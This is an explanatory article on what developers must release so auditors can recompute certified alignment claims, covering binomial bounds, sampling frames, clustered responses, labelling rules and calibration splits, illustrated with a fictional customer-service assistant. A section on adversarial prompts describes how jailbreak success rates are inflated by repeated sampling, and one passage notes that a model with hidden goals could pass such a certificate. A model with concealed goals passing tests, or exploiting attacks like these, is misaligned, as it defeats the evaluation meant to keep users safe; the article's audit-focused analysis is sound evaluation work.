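# Reproducing certified alignment claims: what must be released for an auditor to recompute them

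## What a certified alignment claim says, and what recomputing it means

A certified alignment claim is a statement, backed by a statistical guarantee, that an AI model's failure rate on a given population of prompts is no higher than a given limit. To make this claim, a developer draws a sample of prompts, collects the model's responses, and has people or another model mark each response pass or fail against a written criterion. The developer then uses the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate. The model passes if that bound is within the limit.

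An auditor who has only the final claim, "95% aligned, with 95% confidence", cannot check it. With the records behind the claim, the auditor can redo the arithmetic. With access to the responses and the model as well, the auditor can also question the labels, the prompts and the model's identity.

Researchers now publish such certificates fairly often. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk that a guarded text generator produces unsafe output, *CARE* (2026) limits hallucinations and omissions in medical summaries, and *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) certifies the decisions of a compressed clinical model. All three are research papers rather than system cards, the safety documents that developers publish alongside new models. How many system cards carry a certificate is an open question, but there are two reasons to expect few. The first is that developers have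 no official limit to certify against. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) surveyed regulation in the EU, China and the United States and found no major framework that puts a number on acceptable risk. The second is sample size. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) finds certification infeasible for most current tests of how AI agents recover from failures, because telling apart actions whose success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action. That result applies only partly here, because it concerns picking the best action, which is harder than staying under a fixed limit.

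### A fictional assistant

A fictional assistant answers customers' questions for an electricity supplier. A scoring model gives each drafted response a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.62 or less, the draft goes to the customer. If it is higher, the assistant sends a stock message instead and passes the question to a clerk. A response fails if it misstates a bill or a customer's legal rights, or if it gives advice that could injure someone. The stock message counts as a pass. The developer fixed the cut-off on other data, then drew 1,000 fresh prompts, and human labellers found 36 failures among the 1,000 responses. On this evidence, the developer claims with 95% confidence that at most 5% of responses fail.

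The release behind the claim has four parts:

- the sampling procedure, which records how the developer chose the prompts and generated the responses;
- the calibration data, meaning the labelled examples behind the cut-off, together with the 1,000 that the developer kept apart for the final test;
- the risk code, which turns labels into a failure rate and an upper bound;
- the threshold derivation, which shows how the developer got from the calibration data to 0.62.

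### Alignment as a pass mark

"Alignment" usually means that a model pursues goals that match human values and intentions. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) starts from this usage and then adopts a narrower one, in which a model is aligned if it belongs to a set of functions with a specified, testable behaviour. Certified claims use a similarly narrow sense. They define alignment as the share of outputs that meet a written criterion, which does not directly measure a model's goals. A model with goals its developer would reject would earn the same certificate as one without them if it behaved well on the sampled prompts.

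The meaning of a certified alignment claim therefore depends mostly on its criterion, which varies a great deal. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) defines a response as aligned when it agrees with a reference answer, which most people would call being correct. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings of harm such as toxicity. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* defines a failure as a disagreement between the compressed model and its uncompressed reference, so the certificate would hold even on cases where both are wrong.

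How refusals are counted matters just as much. Chen and colleagues give a refusal a harm score of zero, and note that a system can then meet any limit by refusing everything. Dong and Shinnou count errors only among the answers the system gives. Suppose the fictional assistant had passed 200 of its 1,000 questions to a clerk. Its 36 failures would be 3.6% of all responses but 4.5% of the 800 questions it answered. Counting only those answers would raise the upper bound to about 5.9%, which is over the limit.

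### The claim written out

In full, the assistant's claim would read something like this:

> Version 2.1 of the assistant, run at temperature 0.7 with a filter cut-off of 0.62, breaks the written criterion in at most 5% of its responses to English-language questions that customers type into the supplier's website. An exact one-sided binomial test on 1,000 independently drawn, human-labelled responses supports this at 95% confidence.

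That sentence specifies the model version, the evaluation population, the criterion, the target risk (α, here 5%), the confidence level (1 − δ, here 95%) and the procedure, because changing any of them changes the claim.

The model version has to include the settings. Temperature, for example, controls how random the choice of each word is, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate confidence intervals at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 for the same prompt and model. The evaluation population is the distribution of prompts and conditions of use to which the claim applies, and the guarantee does not hold outside it. Dong and Shinnou assume that test data and deployment data follow the same distribution and that the model and its decoding randomness stay fixed. Even small departures from these conditions can matter. Levy and Perl cite work in which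 leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes of syntax.

The procedure is the part people most often leave vague, and naming the method is not enough to specify it. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of candidate cut-offs fixed in advance, with the permitted chance of error divided among the candidates. Their printed algorithm instead tries every score observed in the calibration data and gives each one the full permitted chance of error. Two people implementing "the method in the paper" could therefore get different cut-offs, only one of which the proof covers.

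### The two figures of 95%

The two numbers in a claim of "95% aligned with 95% confidence" measure different things and need not be equal. The first is the share of acceptable outputs, 1 − α, and the second is the reliability of the testing procedure. *Lumos* (2025) gives an example specification that a response to a harm-eliciting prompt is safe with probability at least 0.99, which a tester might then support at 95% confidence.

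Either figure can move alone. On 36 failures in 1,000, the exact binomial bound is about 4.7% at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence the same data give about 5.2%, and the assistant fails. (The choice of bound matters too: a looser but equally valid formula would have failed it at 95%.)

The 95% confidence level also describes the procedure. Over repeated draws of the data, the procedure certifies a model whose risk exceeds α at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular assistant is under the limit. If a tester examined 100 models, all slightly over the limit, around five might pass, and all of those certificates would be false. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning from stored data, experimentally separates the rate of false certification over all draws from the rate of violations among the certificates issued. With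 δ set at 0.1, the false certification rate was at most 0.078 in any individual test. The theorem does not cap the violation rate among issued certificates at δ. That rate can be as high as δ divided by the share of draws that end in a certificate, so a certificate deserves more suspicion when it comes from a procedure that rarely certifies. The method therefore reports an estimate of that share alongside its threshold.

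Symbols don't reliably identify which figure is meant. Levy and Perl write δ for the failure limit, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses α for the error allowed in the confidence level, and in *C-SafeGen* α also labels a configuration of the generator. An auditor should convert the symbols to a common notation before comparing figures across papers.

### What the guarantee averages over

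Two kinds of guarantee circulate under the same vocabulary. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, define the high-confidence kind. The risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability runs over the draw of the calibration data:

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here λ̂ is the cut-off that the data produced, and R(λ̂) is the system's true risk at that cut-off. The marginal kind comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It promises that the loss L on a new example is at most α on average:

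E[ L(λ̂) ] ≤ α

That average is over both the new example and the calibration draw, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An unlucky draw can therefore leave the system over the limit without violating the guarantee, as long as luckier draws keep the average within it.

Individual calibrations often exceed the target risk even when the marginal guarantee holds. In one experiment in *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a tumour-segmentation model on 1,000 images with α at 0.1, measured the share of tumour pixels it missed on 781 others, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The average was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The guarantee held, but if the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits were above 0.1 (some of that spread comes from the finite test set). Somebody who deploys one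 system has only one calibration set, so marginal validity may offer limited reassurance, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, also suggest that the high-confidence form may be more relevant in practice. The marginal form suits an organisation that recalibrates many systems and cares about the long-run average, but the high-confidence form looks clearly better for a certificate for one named model.

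An auditor cannot assume that a system has only one kind of guarantee. *CARE* controls hallucinations with the marginal method and omissions with the high-confidence method, because the omission filter has two parameters and the marginal method handles only one. An auditor also cannot identify the guarantee from the form of the formula alone. Chen and colleagues aim for the high-confidence form, but their main theorem establishes it only as the sample size goes to infinity, so the stated confidence is approximate for any finite sample.

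Both guarantees also average over prompts. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered false statements out of model answers under a marginal guarantee and found that correctness was substantially lower for subjects likely to be rare in the training data. The high-confidence guarantee would not have prevented this. If one in twenty questions to the electricity supplier were about prepayment meters, and the assistant got half of those wrong, these errors would add 2.5 percentage points to its overall failure rate, so the 5% claim could still be true.

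### Three things called "threshold"

The policy limit α is a decision about how much failure is tolerable, so it cannot be calculated from the data. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set it before testing starts, and they describe setting it as a normative act with consequences for civil liability.

The operating threshold λ is a score cut-off that the developer derives from data. For the assistant, it is 0.62. This value has no fixed relation to 5%, and a different scoring model would need a different cut-off to serve the same purpose.

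*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a test of the hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above α. The model passes only if the observed rate falls below the test's critical value. For the assistant, with 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, an exact test allows at most 38 failures, or 3.8%. With 39 failures the claim fails, though 3.9% is well under the 5% policy limit. When a fallible judge model labels the responses, the critical value can exceed the policy limit. By Feng and colleagues' formula, a judge that flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of good responses would flag 14% of responses from a model whose true failure rate is exactly 5%, so the critical value has to be calculated from 14% instead of 5%.

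A release that says only "the threshold was 0.05" has left two of these numbers out.

### Four ways to check a claim

"Reproducible" covers several different checks, and they need different materials.

| Check | What the auditor does | Materials | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Runs the released code on the released records | Labels, exclusions, code, threshold derivation | Miscounts, a wrong formula, undisclosed exclusions |
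| Re-scoring | Labels the stored responses again | Prompts, responses, criterion, labelling rules | Wrong or inconsistent labels, faulty parsing |
| Rerun | Queries the same model again with the same prompts and settings | Prompts, settings, access to the model version | A changed model, misreported settings, unrepresentative stored responses |
| Replication | Tests the claim on newly sampled prompts with new labels | Sampling procedure, model access, fresh labelling | A lucky sample, prompts unlike the population, tuning to the test set |

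Recomputation takes the least work of these and is the only one that should return the published number exactly, but it is harder than it sounds. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own ranking of eight model variants. The full ranking did not hold up, and four other results depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable, even though the model outputs never changed. Recomputation also takes the labels as given, so a claim can be recomputed exactly and still rest on bad labels.

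Re-scoring checks whether the labels are correct. If it found only three more failures among the assistant's stored responses, the count would reach 39 and the claim would no longer hold. Re-scoring requires the text of the responses, so a release can allow recomputation but not re-scoring. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) describes one such release, with enough material to verify the counts, metrics and intervals but with the raw prompts and responses withheld.

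A rerun tests whether the model still behaves as the records show. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes this from re-scoring stored responses, which is deterministic. Generating new responses reproduces a configuration but may not reproduce the text. For models that a company hosts, the audit in that paper also recorded the date and time of each run, because a provider can change the model without changing its name. The test examples can also change. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared local reruns of three models with the official records of HELM, a public collection of language-model benchmarks. On one benchmark there was nothing to compare, because a change in row order had led the same recipe to select different examples.

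How close a rerun must come to the original result should be settled beforehand. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of reproducibility, which are identical output, a score within a tolerance for the task, and aggregate figures that agree within a declared interval. It treats the word "reproducible" as incomplete until someone names the level and the test. The declared interval is the sensible choice for a sampled failure rate, because an auditor who required exactly 36 failures from the assistant a second time would reject an honest claim most of the time.

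Replication is the strongest check, but also the easiest to read too much into. If the assistant's true failure rate is 3.6%, well within the limit, a fresh sample of 1,000 prompts would still produce 39 or more failures about one time in three, and the assistant would then fail the certification test. A single failed replication of that size is therefore weak evidence that the original claim was false.

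## Publishing how prompts and responses were sampled

The claim about the fictional assistant covers the English-language questions that customers type into the supplier's website. Suppose the developer had instead taken its 1,000 prompts from the help desk's list of frequently asked questions. With 36 failures, the binomial test would still give an upper bound of 4.7%, but that bound would apply only to frequently asked questions, which are probably easier than the rest. An auditor would need a record of how the developer chose the prompts to detect this, because it would not show in the labels or the code.

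A sampling frame is the list or process that a sample comes from. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a test result doesn't generalize beyond its sampling frame, because a type of prompt could almost never appear in the test but make up most of what users send. A model could fail on every such prompt and still get a clean test result, so the result puts no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the distribution of test prompts to that of user prompts.

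Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts can differ from real ones, by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a text-similarity score of about 0.18 with each other and about 0.06 with the real queries. A pass rate on either benchmark therefore gives very little information about everyday use. The benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, since the real queries were ordinary traffic.

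### Independence and exchangeability

The exact binomial test assumes that the responses are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every response comes from the same population and so has the same chance of failing. "Independent" means that knowing that one response failed doesn't change the chance that another did. Feng and colleagues make this assumption about whole records, each made up of a prompt, its response and its label.

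Conformal methods, the family that includes conformal risk control, require only exchangeability, meaning the data are equally likely to appear in any order. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite list. If the developer draws 1,000 questions without replacement from a log of 400,000, the draws are exchangeable but not quite independent, because no entry can come up twice, although the difference is negligible with a log that large.

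In other cases the difference decides the result. Suppose the developer tosses a coin before the evaluation to choose between two system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before each question). The assistant fails 2% of the time with one and 8% with the other. Before the toss, each response has a 5% chance of failing, and the order of the responses carries no information, so they are exchangeable. They aren't independent, because an early failure makes it more likely that the developer is using the worse prompt. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging several distributions, each with independent data, usually gives data that are exchangeable but dependent. Here the failure count would be near 20 or near 80, and the binomial test would pass about half the time instead of the permitted 5%. The developer can avoid this by fixing one system prompt,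 publishing it and limiting the claim to it.

An auditor can partly check exchangeability with a permutation test. The auditor picks a statistic before looking at the data, computes it for the original order, and recomputes it for many random reorderings. Suppose 27 of the assistant's 36 failures fell among the first 500 responses the developer generated. Random shuffling would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 200 tries, so the auditor should suspect that something changed partway through, perhaps the model or the labeller. The test detects only the kind of departure that the chosen statistic reflects. It also compares the 1,000 records only with one another, not with next month's questions. *WATCH* (2025) uses similar reasoning to detect shifts after deployment.

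### What to release

| Release | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompts, with dates | It defines the population that the claim covers |
| Inclusion and exclusion rules, with the number of prompts removed at each step | The developer may have removed difficult prompts |
| Strata (the groups sampled separately) and their weights | The raw failure rate is wrong if the sample's mix differs from the population's |
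| Sampling code, random seed and planned sample size | The auditor can redraw the same prompts and check that none are missing |
| Number of responses per prompt, with a prompt identifier on every record | Repeated responses to one prompt carry less evidence than responses to different prompts |
| System prompt, temperature and other generation settings | They are part of the system that the developer tested |
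| Rules for refusals, errors and timeouts, with counts | They determine which responses enter the failure rate |

Exclusion rules can change a claim even when they look like routine cleaning. If thousands of customers ask how to read a meter, removing duplicates leaves that question in the list only once. The failure rate is then measured over distinct questions, although the claim about the assistant concerns the responses that customers receive.

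Weights can change the result substantially. Suppose the sample had 700 billing questions with 12 failures and 300 questions about legal rights with 24 failures. The raw failure rate is 3.6%. If legal questions make up a tenth of real traffic, the weighted rate is about 2.3%. If they make up half, it is about 4.9%, which is too close to the limit for a sample of this size to pass. The plain binomial test is also not valid for a weighted rate, so the developer would need a formula designed for stratified samples.

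A published seed helps only if the developer committed to it before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer could draw 20 samples with 20 seeds and publish the best one. If the true failure rate were exactly 5%, at least one of the 20 samples would pass about 60% of the time.

Timeouts matter because they may not be random. Suppose the developer made 1,020 attempts and dropped 20 that timed out. A test on all 1,020 would allow at most 39 failures. If four of the dropped attempts would have failed, the total would rise from 36 to 40 and the claim would not hold. Four out of 20 is plausible, since long, complicated questions are probably more likely to time out and to produce errors. A developer who drops timeouts should at least report how many there were and which questions timed out.

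Releases often leave out much of this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists a prompt set, a judging protocol, a version identifier and a scoring rubric as the materials needed to evaluate a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts". Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers typically withhold the prompt set. Developers may have good reasons for this, but an auditor then has to take the whole first row of the table on trust.

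### Several responses to one prompt

The assistant's developer collected one response to each of 1,000 prompts. If it had instead collected five responses to each of 200 prompts, it could still have reported 36 failures in 1,000 responses. But responses to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so that sample would contain less evidence than one response to each of 1,000 prompts.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of total variance that lies between prompts rather than within them. At ρ = 0, two responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and at ρ = 1, all responses to a prompt have the same outcome. With a 3.6% failure rate and ρ = 0.5, if one response to a prompt fails, the next has about a 52% chance of failing too.

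*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey statistics. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For m responses per prompt:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

Dividing 1,000 by 3 gives an effective sample size of about 333. The exact test then allows at most 9 failures, or 2.7%, because a model with a true failure rate of 5% would produce 9 or fewer about 2.8% of the time, but 10 or fewer about 5.3% of the time, just over the permitted 5%. The assistant's 3.6% failure rate corresponds to 12 failures in 333, so it fails the test, and its upper bound rises from 4.7% to about 5.8%.

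This calculation is a shortcut. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into an exact binomial formula, because it isn't a real count of trials. One alternative is a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of failure vary from prompt to prompt. With the same correlation, the limit under that model is about 30 failures in the 1,000 responses. This is a little higher than the shortcut's limit, but 36 failures is still too many.

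With five responses per prompt, the assistant stops passing when the correlation reaches somewhere between 0.1 and 0.15, well below 0.5. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, reports a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, which reduced 2,400 responses to an effective 407. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones. Neither study measured safety failures, so a developer should estimate the correlation from its own records instead of borrowing these figures. An auditor can repeat the estimate if each record has a prompt identifier.

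With 200 prompts, a 3.6% failure rate would not pass however many responses the developer collected per prompt. As the number of responses per prompt grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 400 here, and a sample of 400 allows only 12 failures, or 3.0%. Collecting one response to each of 1,000 prompts avoids this limit and needs no more labelling than collecting five responses to each of 200.

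Prompts can also be related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the examples of several questions about one passage and one question translated into many languages. It corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which treats each cluster as a single observation if its scores are perfectly correlated and makes no adjustment if they are uncorrelated. For the assistant, each cluster might be the questions from one customer. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for such corrections, so a thousand prompts written from 20 templates would have too few.

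Clustering affects conformal guarantees too. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that standard intervals become invalid when calibration and test examples come from groups that aren't exchangeable with each other. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) provides methods for clustered data that require only exchangeability among groups and among observations within each group. These methods cover repeated measurements as a special case.

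Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 leaves the unit of counting unclear. According to Kaur, the card reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts, and that testers sampled five responses per prompt. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, that number could be from 4 to 20. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the nine gave the information about dependence needed to interpret such a result.

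### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A failure rate of 3.6% on 200 prompts could describe those prompts or the population they came from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalised this distinction in report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

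When the questions are fixed, the only randomness is in the model's responses, and a tester can average it out by asking each question many times. Generalized accuracy also depends on which questions were sampled, and repeating them doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The claim about the assistant covers all the questions customers ask, so it requires generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, shows results for one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The confidence intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. According to the summary, the usual shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals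 for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

The report also tries generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. When the regression was well specified, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but these depend on extra assumptions about the data, only some of which an evaluator can check. For a certificate, the narrower intervals don't seem worth the extra assumptions unless the sample is very small, because the exact binomial test needs only independent draws. A developer who uses a mixed model should also publish the simpler binomial interval next to the model's interval.

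The mixed models also helped separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. One set of evaluated models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other with logical arguments to check. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions. This pattern reflects a high intraclass correlation, so repeated responses would add less information on the table task than on the logic task.

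Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can repair an AI agent that always fails on the same tasks by working on those tasks, but they have no such target if it fails on different tasks each time. The researchers ran each task five times and recommend reporting the variance for each task. This is a good reason to collect repeated responses, as long as the developer doesn't count them as independent evidence for the overall rate.

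### Adversarial prompts

The supplier can sample customers' questions from its website log. There is no equivalent log of attacks, because attackers use whatever methods they think will work and switch when those fail. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic.

A claim such as "at most 5% of attacks succeed" is incomplete until the developer specifies which attacks it covers. If the test uses a fixed list of attacks, the percentage describes that list. If a program generates attacks at random, for example by combining harmful requests with different disguises, a random sample of its output supports a bound on the success rate across all the attacks it could produce. Neither result bounds how often an attacker using another method could succeed.

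An attack success rate is the share of attacks that testers judge successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat each rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and what resources the attacker can use. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and are measured well.

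In one published comparison, the Generation Exploitation method had a success rate of 89% on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, against 31% for a rival method. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 responses per harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the rival generated a single final response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests with 49 generation settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

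They also sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of that model, the best specialised attack scored 88%, and many others scored below 60%. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but simple repetition appears to account for much of what the specialised attacks achieved.

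The same ambiguity would affect the assistant in the 200-prompt design. Its 36 failures could fall on as few as 8 prompts or as many as 36, so anywhere from 4% to 18% of prompts could have at least one failure, while 3.6% of responses fail in either case. The response rate is the right measure for a customer who asks once, but for an attacker who can retry, the developer should report the chance of at least one success within a stated number of tries.

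The prompts themselves may also be invalid. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. An auditor can find this problem only by reading the prompts. (Judges can also make different errors on different models, which distorts comparisons even when the prompts are sound.)

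Trials are also hard to count when human attackers adapt as they go. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has run one trial, not 100. An independent trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. If five independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the campaign success rate is still about 45% at 95% confidence. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 campaigns without a success. Even then, the result is evidence of safety only if the same procedure usually succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, so the release should include the results of that comparison.

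## Splitting, labelling and documenting the calibration data

Once the developer has the prompts and responses, people label the responses and the developer decides how to use each labelled example. The fictional assistant's developer used a calibration set to choose the cut-off of 0.62 and a separate certification set of 1,000 responses for the final test. That test found 36 failures against a limit of 38, so changing three labels from pass to fail would reverse the verdict. The release should therefore show auditors how each record got its label and how it was assigned to its set, as well as whether it passed.

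### The history of one record

Suppose a customer asks whether the supplier can disconnect her after one missed payment, and the assistant gives an answer that is arguably wrong. Her record in the release might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | C-0417 | No record is missing or counted twice |
| Source | Website log, 14 March, customer 2291 | The question comes from the claimed population |
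| Duplicates | No other copy of this log entry | Copies do not sit in both sets |
| Split | Certification, assigned 2 April | The assignment came before the labels |
| Guidelines | Version 1.3 | All labellers applied the same criterion |
| Individual labels | Pass, fail, fail, with labeller codes and times | How contested the label is |
| Final label | Fail, by majority | The developer followed its own rule for disagreements |
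| Exclusion | None | Every removal has a reason and a date |
| Access log | Opened on 9 April for the final test | Nobody used the record for tuning |

The dates matter because a developer who already knows the labels could move failures from the certification set to the calibration set. Exclusions made after labelling raise the same concern. The assistant doesn't pass with 39 failures in 1,000, but it does pass with 38 in 999 if the developer drops one failure because the question was "not really in English".

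The same question from two customers should count twice, so both records can stay wherever the random split puts them. But if copies of one log entry, or paraphrases that the developer wrote from a single question, land in both sets, the developer has in effect tuned the system on part of its final test. The safest approach is to group these related records before splitting and assign each group to a single set.

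Existing evaluation databases rarely hold this kind of history. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting framework that includes preregistration, splits and data access, but its platform fills its fields from published material and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries. Of the results they collected, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction, such as the temperature. That figure doesn't measure how often developers document their splits, but they probably don't document them any better.

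### Whose label counts

Suppose three people label each of the assistant's responses and the majority decides. All three vote "fail" on 22 responses, two of them on another 14, and only one on another 19. The majority rule gives 36 failures, and the assistant passes. If one vote were enough, there would be 55 failures and the assistant would clearly not pass. If a failure required all three votes, there would be only 22.

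The majority verdict is also less stable than it looks. Suppose a new panel of three labelled the 33 responses on which the votes were split, and the share of "fail" votes was the chance that a new labeller would also vote "fail". Under this crude assumption, the new panel would produce about 37 failures on average, and 39 or more about three times in ten, with no change to the assistant.

The right rule for combining labellers' votes depends on the criterion. If labellers are checking whether a response misstates a bill, one who looked up the tariff should prevail over two who didn't, because the question is factual. Whether advice could injure someone is more a matter of judgement, and a developer might reasonably let a single "fail" vote decide if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The developer should choose the rule before labelling starts and state it in the claim.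 An auditor who has the individual labels can then recompute the count under other rules and check whether the verdict changes.

Adjudication, the step that settles disagreements, can also bias the count. Suppose the labellers found 44 failures and a senior reviewer, asked to double-check them, overturned eight, leaving 36. Because the reviewer saw only the failures, the count could only go down. A fair review would include a random sample of the passes and hide the running total and the assistant's risk scores from the reviewer. If the labellers also overlook one real failure in ten, 36 recorded failures correspond to about 40 real ones.

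Developers sometimes report the agreement between labellers instead of the labels, which is a poor substitute. Two people who each flagged 36 of the 1,000 responses at random would agree on about 93% of them, because both would pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, but it can't detect errors that the labellers share. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.92 between two readers who judged whether errors in legal texts were serious. Both readers were sessions of the same AI model, as Gracia points out, so they may well have made the same mistakes.

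The scoring method can matter more than the individual labels. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran about 60,000 safety evaluations of six leading models and used a language model to score many of the responses. A simple keyword rule for detecting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. These scores were automated, so the result doesn't show how much human labellers would differ, but it suggests that an auditor should ask for the labelling guidelines, including every version and the date of each change, before reading much into a margin of two failures.

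### Why the final test needs its own data

The exact binomial test assumes that the developer fixed the system without looking at the test labels. Suppose the assistant failed on 55 of the 1,000 certification prompts. The developer writes correct answers to 20 of the failed questions into the system prompt, reruns the same 1,000 prompts and finds 35 failures. The system now passes. But unless those 20 questions are common, the failure rate on new questions has barely changed, so the certificate would be worthless.

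Choosing a cut-off on the certification set is a milder version of the same mistake. A developer who tries many cut-offs and keeps one that passes will tend to keep one that got lucky on those responses. The choice would be valid if the developer divided the permitted 5% chance of error among a fixed list of candidates, as Dong and Shinnou's proof requires. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5%, and the number of failures the test allows in 1,000 falls from 38 to 32, so the assistant's 36 failures would be too many. This method also relies on the developer to disclose every candidate it tried, which an auditor can't verify from the result. Choosing the cut-off on separate data makes the audit easier, although the auditor still has to trust the access log.

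Leakage can void a guarantee even when the method looks careful. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample to a published rule for models that answer only when their uncertainty score is low enough. The rule tries every score in the calibration set as a cut-off and keeps the largest one at which the same data meet the target, with a small safety correction. With 25 calibration examples and a target error rate of 20%, the true error rate among accepted answers is about 20.8%, which Wang and colleagues calculated by enumerating the possible outcomes rather than by simulation. The excess is small, and on three real question-answering benchmarks the rule's error rate never exceeded 20.3%, but a certificate should hold without relying on a favourable data distribution.

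*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* offers a good model of how to separate the data. Its procedure, CERTA, decides when a compressed model may stand in for the full one. The researchers had 2,500 decisions from 2,484 patients and assigned whole patients to either a calibration half or a test half. They then divided the calibration half by purpose:

- 250 decisions supplied a list of 50 candidate cut-offs.
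- 1,000 decisions served to compute the upper bounds. Four of these came from patients who already had a decision in the set, so the researchers kept one decision per patient and used 996.

CERTA uses the 996 decisions to choose among the candidates, so it corrects for that choice by dividing a permitted error of 10% among 50 cut-offs, two types of decision and two compressed versions, which leaves 0.05% for each bound. The researchers used the 1,250 test decisions only once, to evaluate the result.

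The paper also reports a second analysis, which builds the list and computes the bounds on the same data. In this analysis, running the system at a 5% target risk costs 25.8% to 40.2% as much as running the full model, depending on the model. With the data properly separated, the range is 26.7% to 48.4%. The median difference is one percentage point and the largest is 8.2. The main results table uses the lower figures and labels them as estimates, because the formal guarantee covers only the separated analysis. An auditor who sees "25.8%" in a press release should ask which analysis it came from.

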